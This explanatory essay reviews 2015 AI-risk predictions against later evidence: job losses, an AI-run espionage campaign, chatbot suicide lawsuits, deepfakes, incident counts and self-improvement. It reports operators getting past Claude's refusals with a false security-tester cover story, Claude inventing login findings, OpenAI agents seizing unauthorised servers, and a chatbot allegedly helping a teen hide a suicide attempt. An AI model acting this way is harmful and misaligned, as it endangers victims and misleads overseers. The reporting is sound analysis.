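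This is the best evidence against an emergency for graduates, but unemployment is an imprecise measure of what Brynjolfsson and his colleagues describe, because a graduate who wanted to be a programmer and now manages a shop still counts as employed. In the ADP sample, growth in less exposed jobs offset most of the losses, and total employment at ages 22 to 25 fell by only 1.9%.

Other results are mixed. *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (2025) found that earnings had risen in the more exposed occupations, with little or no effect on unemployment. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026), which Brynjolfsson directs, cites a study by Johnston and Makridis that links exposure to higher employment across whole sectors, and one by Tucker, at the Census Bureau, that finds less hiring of young people in exposed industries. Some of the trends Tucker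 found may have begun before ChatGPT's release. The Miami Herald reported that economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found advertised vacancies had fallen further in exposed occupations, but that the divergence started before ChatGPT's release.

### Missing jobs and announced layoffs

US unemployment was low in November 2026, at 4.0%, but employers cut a net 6,000 jobs that month, according to IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Tracks 208,000 Announced AI Layoffs* (2026). Few people were losing jobs or finding new ones.

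The Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, two research and policy groups, estimated that the United States had about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if growth had continued at its 2005–19 pace (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. In industries that use a lot of AI, the share of job advertisements aimed at beginners was 3–8% below its recent average, while in other industries it had hardly changed.

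The fall of 700,000 is a count, but the estimate of 1.5 million missing jobs depends on the trend line. If white-collar jobs had been due to grow about two thirds of a percentage point a year more slowly after 2019, no jobs would be missing. The groups themselves mention higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as other possible causes.

Goldman Sachs made a narrower count, of layoffs that companies themselves blamed on AI, and found 208,000 between May 2023 and October 2026. Such announcements are poor evidence of what AI did. A company that hired too many people can blame AI when it lays some of them off, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has said that some firms do blame AI for layoffs they would have made anyway. The announcements also leave out jobs that disappear because nobody replaces a person who leaves. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that keeps its own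 count, recorded 38,579 cuts attributed to AI in May 2026, 1,265 in October and 20,992 in November. Changes in what AI can do do not explain a thirtyfold drop between May and October, so the series mostly tracks what employers choose to say.

Goldman also estimated that data centre construction employment was 319,000 jobs above trend. The difference between the two figures does not measure net losses, because they cover different periods and one is a count of announcements while the other is an estimate of actual employment. Goldman Sachs' *The Jobs AI Is Likely to Boost and Those It May Disrupt*, published earlier in the year, gave a better estimate of net losses, putting the effect of AI over the previous year at about 16,000 fewer jobs a month and 0.1 percentage points more unemployment. Fortune (2026) reported in June that the bank had lowered the job-loss estimate to 11,000 a month,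 mainly because of data centre construction. Construction vacancies, such as those for electricians, are unlikely to help unemployed customer service workers much.

Employers reported milder effects in a confidential survey published in December 2026 by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Infobae's *Goldman Sachs contó 208.000 despidos en Estados Unidos* (2026) describes the survey, which covered more than 8,000 employers and 22,000 workers in 13 countries. Among firms that used AI, 11% had cut staff in the past year and 39% had added some. Among firms that didn't, 12% had cut staff. Only 9% of the AI users that had made cuts said AI played an important role in them. But where AI did play a part, 47% of employers said that inexperienced staff had suffered more, while 9% said that experienced staff had. Firms that use AI may be growing for other reasons, so the survey can't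 show that AI creates jobs. Like the US payroll data, it suggests that inexperienced workers lose out first.

### More code than products

Dietterich and Horvitz assumed that AI would raise productivity, and worried about who would benefit. In programming, the occupation where people use AI most heavily, the size of the gain depends on the measure. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose research MIT Sloan described in September 2026, found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match.

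At the upper figure, programmers were producing 2.8 times as much code activity but only 1.3 times as many releases, so each release took more than twice as much activity. Somebody still has to decide what to build, check that it works and persuade people to use it, and checking had already become a bottleneck at the company whose 802 developers He and colleagues followed. A 30% rise in releases would be a large gain in most industries, but employers earn money from products that customers want. If downloads haven't kept up, there may be less new wealth to share than one would expect from the amount of code.

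If AI did most of a young programmer's job well, releases should have risen more. Employers may instead have stopped hiring beginners because of what they expect AI to do soon, or because they already had enough code and were short of other things.

### Who gets the gains

Some young people looking for their first office job in the United States have probably been harmed, and AI is probably one of the causes, though the evidence for the harm is considerably better than the evidence that AI contributed to it. The harm has been modest so far, well short of the mass unemployment people often fear, but losing the first step of a career can matter for a long time. The October list deserves little credit for predicting how AI would cause harm, because it named no mechanism for jobs, and the one it named for wages hasn't shown up in US or Danish pay records.

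Its advice to study the question has fared well. In 2015 nobody could track the employment of 23-year-olds in exposed occupations month by month, but the Stanford lab now publishes that data.

The hoped-for policies to spread the gains from AI remain mostly untried, so they can't yet be said to have failed. Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents on the economy, argued in an essay in late 2026 that governments should aim for full employment instead of relying on cash payments to people who lose their jobs. Irwin and Brown report that he proposed using revenue from AI-driven productivity to create jobs in caregiving, education and public services. He reasons that workers with several job offers can demand better pay, which Autor, Dube and McGrew saw happen after the pandemic. Encouragingly, wage gaps narrowed then without any technology being slowed. But this depended on employers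 being desperate for staff, and they were hardly hiring in the white-collar jobs most exposed to AI.

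## Harms the lists left out: an AI-run spying campaign and other cases

The October 2015 list has no class for people using a working AI system to do harm, or for a system harming its user in ordinary conversation. It also doesn't cover discrimination or sexual deepfakes, which are realistic fake sexual images or videos of real people.

### The espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed that somebody was using Claude Code, its coding agent, to break into other organisations' computers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributed the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a "handful" of successful intrusions.

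Anthropic estimated that AI did 80–90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets, and Claude agents did most of the rest, including sorting the stolen data by its intelligence value. The agents stopped at a few points for a person to approve the next step. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. By contrast, an attacker the company had caught in June 2025 had directed the work closely.

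Anthropic trains Claude to refuse such work, but the operators got round this by claiming to be employees of legitimate security firms doing defensive tests. Dietterich and Horvitz's remedy of working out what people intend was little help here, because the operators intended harm and lied about it.

Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for instance by claiming to have login details that did not work. The operators therefore had to check its results, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. That obstacle had shrunk by July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without anyone directing them.

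Outsiders could check very little of this. Anthropic named no victims, did not explain how it linked the group to the Chinese state, and published none of the technical traces that security companies normally share to help others look for the same attackers. Martin Zugec of the security company Bitdefender told the BBC that the report made bold claims without verifiable evidence. Anthropic also has a commercial interest, since it recommends Claude to defenders in the same report.

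The 80–90% figure is hard to interpret because Anthropic doesn't say whether it measured commands, hours or something else. Choosing a target takes a person little time but may matter more than thousands of automated requests. Still, a company has little to gain from inventing a story in which its own product helped spies. The central claim, that agents can carry out most steps of a break-in, is also easier to believe after the events at Hugging Face.

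Such misuse has continued. Malpedia, an online catalogue of malicious software, lists 37 groups under Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report, though they may not all have been hackers.

### Chatbots and suicide

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after discussing it with ChatGPT for months. On 26 August his parents sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in a San Francisco court. Their *Complaint* (2025) makes seven legal claims, including wrongful death, negligence and defective design. They allege that ChatGPT validated their son's suicidal thoughts, gave him dangerous information and helped him hide an earlier attempt (Carrier Management, 2025). They also allege that OpenAI's systems detected how serious the conversations were but did not end them, because the company put engagement ahead of safety (Fortune, 2025).

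OpenAI answered in November that the death was a tragedy but that ChatGPT had not caused it. In its court filing, the company said that the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it his suicidal thoughts began several years before he first used it (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025)). Both sides' descriptions of the conversations could be accurate, because a chatbot can recommend help that often over several months and still give harmful replies in other messages.

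Court rulings up to April 2026 were mostly about whether such cases could go ahead. The Raines' case was still pending in March 2026, according to the encyclopaedia entry *Raine v. OpenAI*. In April, federal judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause a suit alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged the delusions of a man who then killed his mother and himself (Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026)). OpenAI had objected that relatives were suing over the same tragedy in two courts. Seeborg replied that whether ChatGPT contributed to the mother's death was not necessarily the same question as whether it contributed to her son's suicide, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

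Megan Garcia had earlier sued Google and the chatbot company Character.AI over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed, but the companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so the case will probably never reach a verdict.

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that in a given week about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, those shares would be about 1.2 million and 560,000 people.

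These figures don't measure harm done by ChatGPT. About one American adult in twenty has serious thoughts of suicide in a given year, so any service with hundreds of millions of users will have many who are at risk. To measure the harm, researchers would have to compare similar people who do and don't confide in chatbots. But with so many users at risk, even rare bad replies could harm many people. If only one in a thousand of those 1.2 million people received a reply that made things worse, that would be 1,200 people a week.

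The case partly fits the 2015 list. Dietterich and Horvitz's test for a Sorcerer's Apprentice failure was whether people would call the behavior normal or reasonable, and few would say that of what the Raines describe. Sycophancy may have played a part. But anyone using the 2015 article as a checklist would have looked for dangers in cars, hospitals and financial markets rather than in a teenager's conversations.

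### Sexual deepfakes

"Nudification" apps turn ordinary photographs of people into realistic sexual images. They do what their users ask, but usually harm someone else, who never consented. Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) reports that such tools became popular from 2017 and that people have downloaded pornographic deepfake apps hundreds of millions of times. It also reports that Grok, the chatbot built into Elon Musk's social network X, contributed to millions of sexual images of people who had not consented, including children.

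The German think tank Agora Digital Transformation found pornographic deepfakes associated with fifty European parliamentarians. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, lists reports from Texas, Illinois and Tasmania of fake nude images with schoolchildren's faces. In at least two of these cases, classmates had reportedly made or posted the images.

Grok's images caused worldwide outrage, and in May 2026 EU lawmakers and member states agreed on a ban, which took effect on 2 December (Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026)). According to the wording quoted in Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026), nobody may sell, put into service or use an AI system that generates realistic material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or the person in sexually explicit activities, without that person's explicit consent. A separate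 clause bans systems that generate child sexual abuse material.

Entrevue reports that the EU's ban on non-consensual AI-generated nudes also covers services without sufficient protection against generating them, so both general-purpose chatbots and dedicated apps could violate it. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. On the ban's first day, the European Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing to keep nudification apps off their services (The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026)).

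Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped to design the ban, said he wanted to ban the technology instead of reprimanding platforms. The US Take It Down Act of 2025 instead makes it a crime to publish such images. A ban on the tool can prevent an image from being made, but it is harder to enforce against an app that runs outside the EU. Philipp Hacker, a law professor at the European University Viadrina, expects the ban to make these images harder to produce and to push large companies to think more about safeguards. Nobody can yet judge the results, and the Commission's guidelines on how the ban applies are still a draft, open for comment until 8 January 2027.

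### How much the list missed

The AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm from AI, gives a rough measure of the gap between the 2015 lists and later harms. Its *MIT* page sorts 988 incidents into the seven domains of the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of AI risks.

Here, an incident falls inside the five classes if an AI system failed at its job, someone attacked it, people relied on it too much, or it affected jobs or the distribution of wealth. It falls outside if the system did what a malicious user wanted, or if the harm was discrimination or offensive content. The rule applies to whole domains because the page gives counts for only the largest subdivisions.

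| MIT domain | Incidents | Nearest class in the October 2015 list | Inside? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious actors and misuse | 283 | None | No |
| System safety, failures and limitations | 261 | Bugs; Sorcerer's Apprentice | Yes |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 219 | None | No |
| Misinformation | 109 | Bugs, on a broad reading | Arguable |
| Privacy and security | 76 | Cyberattacks | Yes |
| The other two domains together | 40 | Shared autonomy; socioeconomic effects | Yes |

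The five classes cover 377 incidents (38%) without misinformation and 486 (49%) with it. The misinformation domain consists almost entirely of systems that accidentally stated something false, which is arguably a failure to behave properly. Deliberate disinformation belongs to the malicious domain.

Both figures are slightly too high, because the domains counted as inside the lists include some privacy leaks without an attacker and some cases of emotional dependence on chatbots. Treating all discrimination and offensive content as bugs too could bring the share to 71%, but "bug" would then mean little more than "bad result".

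The share of incidents in the five classes has probably fallen since. In a larger set of incidents, the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* attributes 35% to malicious actors overall and 57% for 2025, which leaves at most 43% of the 2025 incidents for the five classes. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) combined three databases and found 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and September 2026. Malicious use made up 43% of them and system safety 13%.

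Of the 426 malicious incidents in the MIT data, 329 were fraud, scams or manipulation of particular people, so spying is not typical of these cases.

### Why the counts mislead

Each entry in the AI Incident Database counts once, though entries can describe very different amounts of harm. In one, scammers reportedly used an AI-generated picture of a missing puppy to demand vet fees from a couple in Florida. In another, a Taiwanese gang allegedly used voice-changing software to cheat more than 20,000 people out of at least $28 million.

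The editors' choices also affect which incidents end up in the database. Of the 148 incidents added between May and July 2026, at least 15 concern Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. Atherton, who edits the roundup, says that reports of AI-generated videos during Kosovo's election led him to search the local press for earlier cases. He warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

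Different registers also give very different totals. The AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The OECD's monitor, which gathers news reports automatically, counted 435 in a single month at the start of 2026 (Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*). The types of incident they record differ too. *RiskNet* (2026), another collection built from news, puts 18% of its incidents under cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm, a category that is small in the MIT data.

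Allmendinger and colleagues show how the selection of incidents can reverse which type looks more common. They wanted to know whether companies warn their investors about AI risks, so they kept only the 1,901 incidents they could match to a US-registered company's filings. The malicious share fell from 43% to 8%, and the system safety share rose from 13% to 30%. One reason is that reports of scams often omit whose AI the criminals used. No company was named for 1,706 of the 3,828 malicious incidents. A study limited to these companies would have made the 2015 list look much better.

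Some harms rarely become news. The MIT AI Risk Repository has no more than three socioeconomic and environmental incidents in any year, although US payroll records show employment falling among young people in occupations exposed to AI. When a company doesn't hire a graduate, there is no incident to report. Car crashes are under-counted too. The US investigation of Tesla's Autopilot alone covered nearly as many crashes as the table has incidents of every kind. Dietterich and Horvitz's list included both classes of harm, so under-counting them makes the list look less accurate than it was.

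Reporters also tire of old subjects and find new ones. According to TIME, reports of AI discrimination fell in 2025 while reports of harm to chatbot users rose. That might reflect a real change, but discrimination is easy to miss because a rejected job applicant rarely learns how a computer scored the application. Companies seldom fill such gaps, and in the filings that Allmendinger and colleagues examined, companies reported fewer than 2% of their own incidents.

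A language model sorts the incidents in the MIT tracker, which adds a smaller uncertainty. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) found that the best models agreed with experts about as well as two experts agreed with each other, but the test used only ten incidents, so one different answer would have changed a model's score for the domain by ten percentage points.

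The counts are good evidence that the list has no category for much of the harm people report. They can't show what share of all AI harm the list missed, or whether fraud does more damage than faulty driver-assistance systems.

### What the authors could have known

Dietterich and Horvitz did not claim their list was complete. They were addressing computer scientists, and they ended by asking for work on a "broader constellation of risks" that might emerge later. Russell and colleagues said their examples were not exhaustive, and their research priorities covered weapons, privacy and law. Together, the two articles gave a fuller picture than either did alone.

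Deepfakes and harm to chatbot users are the easiest omissions to excuse. In 2015 no program could make a convincing fake video from a photograph, and teenagers did not spend months confiding in Siri. But there had been a hint of the harm to chatbot users in the 1960s, when Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, was disturbed to see people confide in ELIZA, his very simple chatbot.

The omission of AI-run attacks is harder to excuse, since Dietterich himself had warned of them that March. Much of the defence against misuse has turned out to be technical, from training models to refuse harmful requests to detecting suspicious accounts. Misuse was therefore not only a matter for the police, and it would have fitted even a list limited to problems that researchers can solve. Experts continued to overlook the subject. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025)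 compared recorded incidents with the risks that developers and researchers had described. According to Allmendinger and colleagues, it found that those descriptions gave little attention to fraud and manipulation.

Discrimination is the most serious omission, because computer scientists were already studying it. In 2013 Latanya Sweeney of Harvard showed that searches for names more common among Black Americans were more likely to bring up advertisements suggesting an arrest record. In the summer of 2015, before the October list, Google apologised after its photo app labelled two Black people as gorillas.

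Researchers had even given fairness a mathematical definition. In *Fairness Through Awareness* (2012), Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed that a system should treat similar people similarly. If *M*(*x*) is the set of probabilities that a system assigns to its possible decisions about a person *x*, they required that for any two people

*D*(*M*(*x*), *M*(*y*)) ≤ *d*(*x*, *y*).

Here *d* measures how much the two people differ in ways that matter for the decision, and *D* measures how much their probabilities differ. If *d* is 0.05 for two job applicants, their chances of an interview may differ by at most five percentage points. Choosing *d* is hard because people disagree about which differences matter. Dwork, like Horvitz, worked at Microsoft Research when she published this, so the subject was not remote from the list's intended readers.

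Russell and colleagues came a little closer by warning that automation might widen income gaps "along lines of race, class, and gender", but they were writing about who loses work, not how a computer judges an applicant.

The omission of discrimination matters even if discrimination is a kind of bug, and so covered by Dietterich and Horvitz's call for guarantees that machine learning systems would "behave properly". Amazon's experimental hiring tool suggests why. Between 2014 and 2017 the company reportedly trained it on ten years of résumés, most of them from men, and it allegedly showed gender bias in its rankings (AI Incident Database's *Enterprise AI systems*). Such a system can reproduce its training data faithfully and pass every test of accuracy against past decisions. An engineer looking for errors would find none unless someone had also asked whether those decisions were fair.

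## Runaway self-improvement: the 2015 argument against it and the evidence since

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at designing machines would design a still better one, and that an intelligence explosion would follow. Dietterich and Horvitz cited him in October 2015 but doubted his conclusion. They argued that AI research had made little progress towards general intelligence, and that runaway self-design ran counter to what computer scientists knew about the limits that computational complexity places on learning and reasoning. They admitted that nobody had explored the possibility deeply in formal work, and wrote that self-design "might still lead to significant jumps in competencies".

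The remark about general intelligence was fair in 2015 but is now outdated, because a single language model can write software, prove theorems and find security flaws. The complexity argument has held up better because it doesn't depend on how good AI was in 2015.

### What complexity rules out

Suppose a delivery company has to make *n* yes-or-no decisions and can find the best combination only by trying all 2ⁿ of them. With 100 decisions, a computer that tries 10¹⁸ combinations a second needs about 40,000 years. A computer a million times as fast needs about 15 days, but 20 more decisions bring the time back to about 40,000 years, because 2²⁰ is about a million. Each time a machine doubled its own speed, it could handle only one more decision in the same time, so it would get better at this problem very slowly.

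Many practical problems seem to be like this. Computer scientists call a problem NP-hard if a fast exact method for it would also give a fast method for every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Nobody has found such a method, and most researchers believe none exists, though the question, known as P versus NP, was still open in late November 2026. Dietterich (2015) wrote in *How To Create an Intelligence Explosion*, an essay for the website Edge, that virtually all interesting inference problems are NP-hard. His examples were finding the best strategy in a game, optimising under complicated constraints, proving theorems and working out the structures of molecules.

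The usual reply is that these limits concern exact solutions to the worst cases, while progress mostly needs good solutions to typical ones. A delivery company can do well with a route slightly longer than the shortest. For round trips on an ordinary map, a fast method from 1976 guarantees a route at most 50% longer than the shortest. Real problems also tend to have patterns that a program can exploit. Engineers who check chip designs routinely use programs to solve logic problems with a million variables, although the same programs fail on some artificial problems with a few hundred.

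Dietterich's own examples support this reply. AI systems have since beaten the best players of Go, predicted the shapes of most known proteins and proved theorems that had been open for decades. None of this required a fast exact method for an NP-hard problem. People face the same limits, so complexity can't explain why a machine would stop improving at about the human level. Complexity would still keep some tasks out of reach however often a machine redesigned itself, such as guessing a random 128-digit binary key by trial and error.

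Dietterich anticipated much of this. He wrote that progress in algorithms generally comes from finding a simplifying structure that avoids exponential complexity, and that an explosion would require a system to find such structures repeatedly. If so, whether an explosion is possible depends on how many such structures remain and how fast AI can find them, and the complexity argument alone can't rule one out.

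### Dietterich's four steps

According to the Edge essay, an intelligence explosion requires a system to repeat four steps. First, the system runs experiments, because reasoning alone seldom extends knowledge. Second, it discovers structures that let it avoid intractable searches. Third, it designs new algorithms and computing devices that exploit these structures. Fourth, it gives these devices the autonomy and resources to start the cycle again, which is the only step Dietterich considered dangerous.

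Machines could already run some experiments in 2015, in a few automated laboratories. This is easier in AI research, where an experiment is usually a program, so an agent can write training code, run it and read the results without handling equipment. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) describe AI systems helping with every stage of AI research, from choosing ideas to analysing results, but they found little data on how well AI handles large training runs.

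The discovery of shortcuts has gone further than the 2015 argument suggested. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, in which language models propose changes to a program, automatic tests score the results, and the best versions become the starting point for further changes. It found a way to multiply two 4×4 grids of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where the best general method since 1969 had needed 49. The discovery was structural but small, and multiplying such grids is not an exponentially hard problem.

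Mathematics provides more dramatic evidence. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published by OpenAI, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, says OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year when an improved model suddenly began solving them one after another. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a December 2026 analysis on LessWrong, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results. However, Dietterich had named mathematics as a special case where pure reasoning can extend knowledge. Pachocki accepts that AI research relies more on experiments, but says researchers in the field have often missed simple ideas for years. If so, a model with good ideas could discover a lot without many more experiments.

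AI has also started to design parts of its own successors. AlphaEvolve made an important operation in the training of Google's Gemini models 23% faster, which cut total training time by about 1%. It also simplified a circuit in one of Google's AI chips. This is literally self-improvement, but a 1% saving doesn't speed up the next round of research much.

AI-written code is more common but harder to interpret as evidence. Chan and colleagues cite a estimate that AI writes 50% of new code at Google. By September 2026, Claude was writing over 90% of Anthropic's code contributions, according to the company's securities filing. Writing most of the code is different from deciding what to try, and a July 2026 test separated the two better.

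METR tested six models on a contest in which volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. Since May 2024, the volunteers had cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two, through 82 recorded improvements. METR estimated that each further 1% had cost them about 16 hours of work, or $2,500, including time spent on ideas that failed. The models started from the March 2026 record, worked alone and could each spend up to $10,000. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that the two best models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, achieved speed-ups of about 1% and 1.5%, while GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real improvement. At METR's estimated rate, people would have achieved about 4% for $10,000. The contest's maintainer thought that about 70% of the models' ideas were usable in principle, but many weren't very original.

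The estimate of human costs is rough, and stronger models have come out since. But even in November, the most important contributions still needed people. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said METR's later study of the company found that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

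### Whether it is easy to limit the resources

In 2015 Dietterich knew of no system that had granted autonomy and resources to its own creations, and he thought people could keep it that way. He wrote that a devious machine talking its way into more resources made great science fiction, but that "in practice it is easy to limit the resources" a new system may use, as engineers do whenever they test a device. By December 2026 no company had reported a full case, in which an AI system trains a successor and sets it to work without human approval.

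Dietterich was partly right. Training a leading model takes an enormous number of chips for weeks or months, and it would be hard for an agent to take them unnoticed. But a limit on what a system may use depends on the security that enforces it, and in July 2026 OpenAI's agents took administrator control of servers that nobody had authorised them to use. The break-in showed that resources can be harder to limit than he thought, though it was not an example of his last step, because the agents didn't train new models on those servers.

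A bigger gap in Dietterich's argument is that nobody needs to trick a company into giving AI more resources. If a new model speeds up research, its developer has every reason to give it more chips and use it to help develop the next one. Requiring people to approve each round does little to slow this cycle if they nearly always say yes. He wrote that experiments, discoveries and automated design "pose no danger of an intelligence chain reaction" by themselves, but that holds only if the people who supply the resources are willing to stop.

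He did ask for this, writing that people must understand new capabilities before devoting large resources to them. Pachocki now proposes a version of the same rule, in which developers would agree on a measured limit and not cross it until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a voluntary worldwide slowdown. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed. An engineer can easily cap the chips available to one experiment, but getting rival companies to accept a cap is a political problem. The Edge essay includes little about that problem beyond a warning that rules on automated design would be hard to enforce.

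### When feedback runs away

A simple model shows what would make this cycle explosive. Let *S* be the quality of AI software, for instance how much a developer can achieve with a fixed number of chips, and let *E* be the total research effort so far. Suppose that each doubling of *E* produces *r* doublings of *S*. Doubling *S* once then requires *E* to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*).

Now suppose that AI does the research, so effort per month grows in proportion to *S*. Each new doubling needs 2^(1/*r*) times as much additional effort as the previous one, but twice as much effort goes in every month. Each doubling therefore takes

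2^(1/*r*) / 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1)

times as long as the one before. If *r* is 1.25, that ratio is 0.87, and if *r* is 0.8, it is 1.19. The table starts with a doubling that takes 12 months.

| Doubling | Months if *r* = 1.25 | Months if *r* = 1 | Months if *r* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| 2 | 10.4 | 12.0 | 14.3 |
| 3 | 9.1 | 12.0 | 17.0 |
| 4 | 7.9 | 12.0 | 20.2 |
| 5 | 6.9 | 12.0 | 24.0 |

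With *r* at 1.25, doubling times shrink so fast that an endless series of doublings would take less than eight years. Nothing real can double forever, so the model must fail at some point, but possibly only after software had become vastly better. With *r* at 0.8, AI still speeds up research compared with people working alone, but progress gradually slows. Complexity affects *r*. In the delivery company's problem, where doubling the computing power adds one to *n*, going from 100 decisions to 200 would take 2¹⁰⁰ times as much power, and feedback would soon fade. If researchers keep finding shortcuts, *r* can stay high.

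Estimates of *r* fall on both sides of 1. The research organisation Epoch AI studied how several kinds of software improved as people put more work into them, and estimated *r* at about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish and about 1.4 for image recognition. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of the research group Forethought, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), used a range from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2. That range allows anything from feedback that soon dies out to an explosion much faster than the one in the table. Researchers' computing power was also growing during the periods the historical data cover, so some of the progress credited to their work may have come from better hardware.

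The main objection to the model is that research needs more than thinking. Somebody has to test the ideas, which takes computing power. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the speed of software progress is proportional to

(labour)^0.55 × (computing power for research)^0.45.

If AI does all the labour but the number of chips stays fixed, effort grows in proportion to *S*^0.55 instead of *S*, and each doubling takes 2^(1/*r* − 0.55) times as long as the one before. For *r* = 1.25 that factor is 1.19, so progress slows down just as it did for *r* = 0.8 without the bottleneck. An explosion would need an *r* above 1/0.55, or about 1.8.

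Better software, however, reduces the computing power each experiment needs, so researchers can run more experiments on the same chips. This weakens the bottleneck, but some ideas work only in large models, so researchers may need ever larger experiments to learn anything useful. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to determine whether labour could replace computing power, using data on four AI companies from 2014 to 2024. They found that it largely could in one version of their analysis, but not in another that accounted for the growing size of the leading experiments.

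### Measurements from late 2026

The past growth of other software can't show what is happening inside AI companies now. In October and November 2026, figures for three of them became public, all based on the companies' own data. *METR's Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the figures for Anthropic. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the OpenAI record that Pachocki had released. Google DeepMind's report on its own progress appeared in an October article by Decrypt.

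| Company | Measure | Pace compared with before | Role of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Combined score on many benchmarks | 1.9 times since October 2025 | About 80% of the speed-up, by METR's estimate |
| Google DeepMind | Internal capability index | No significant change | Wrote most production code |
| OpenAI | Error in predicting the company's own code | 7.1 times since February 2026 | A "smaller part", by OpenAI's estimate |

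These numbers can't be ranked against one another, because each company used a different scale. Each also needs some unpacking.

### Anthropic

METR worked with Anthropic's data from 12 August to 29 October and interviewed about 15 employees. The 1.9 in the table has a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a true figure near 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it. Some of the people involved had expected much less. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

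The result ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR acknowledged that its index may exaggerate real progress because it measures tasks that are easy to check, and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), by a LessWrong user, suggests that the data fit quite well if Anthropic's scores jumped once, when it introduced its larger Mythos models, and then rose 1.63 times as fast as before. The faster growth after the jump might be feedback, but the jump itself would not be, since it would come from the models' larger size.

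METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training didn't cause the speed-up, but that leaves out the computing power used to test ideas. Tadepalli argues that if AI made Anthropic's researchers faster, the company had a strong incentive to give them more chips for experiments, and he calculates that AI's own share of the speed-up then falls below half. His objection affects the explanation for the speed-up more than the pace of progress. If Anthropic bought the chips because AI had made its staff more productive, AI still contributed indirectly. But feedback that needs a steady supply of new chips is slower and easier to regulate than feedback through software alone. Tadepalli concludes that his result favours rules limiting computing power for research.

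Anthropic's employees gave far higher figures, estimating in informal polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. Under Greenblatt's formula, 12 times the labour with unchanged computing power would make progress about 3.9 times as fast (12^0.55), roughly double what METR found. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, with good reason. In its own 2025 trial, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI while believing that it had made them about 20% faster. The AI tools were much weaker then, but the trial has become hard to repeat. METR recruited 57 developers for a second one, but by February 2026 wider use of AI had made its effect harder to measure, partly because many developers no longer wanted to work without it (METR, 2026).

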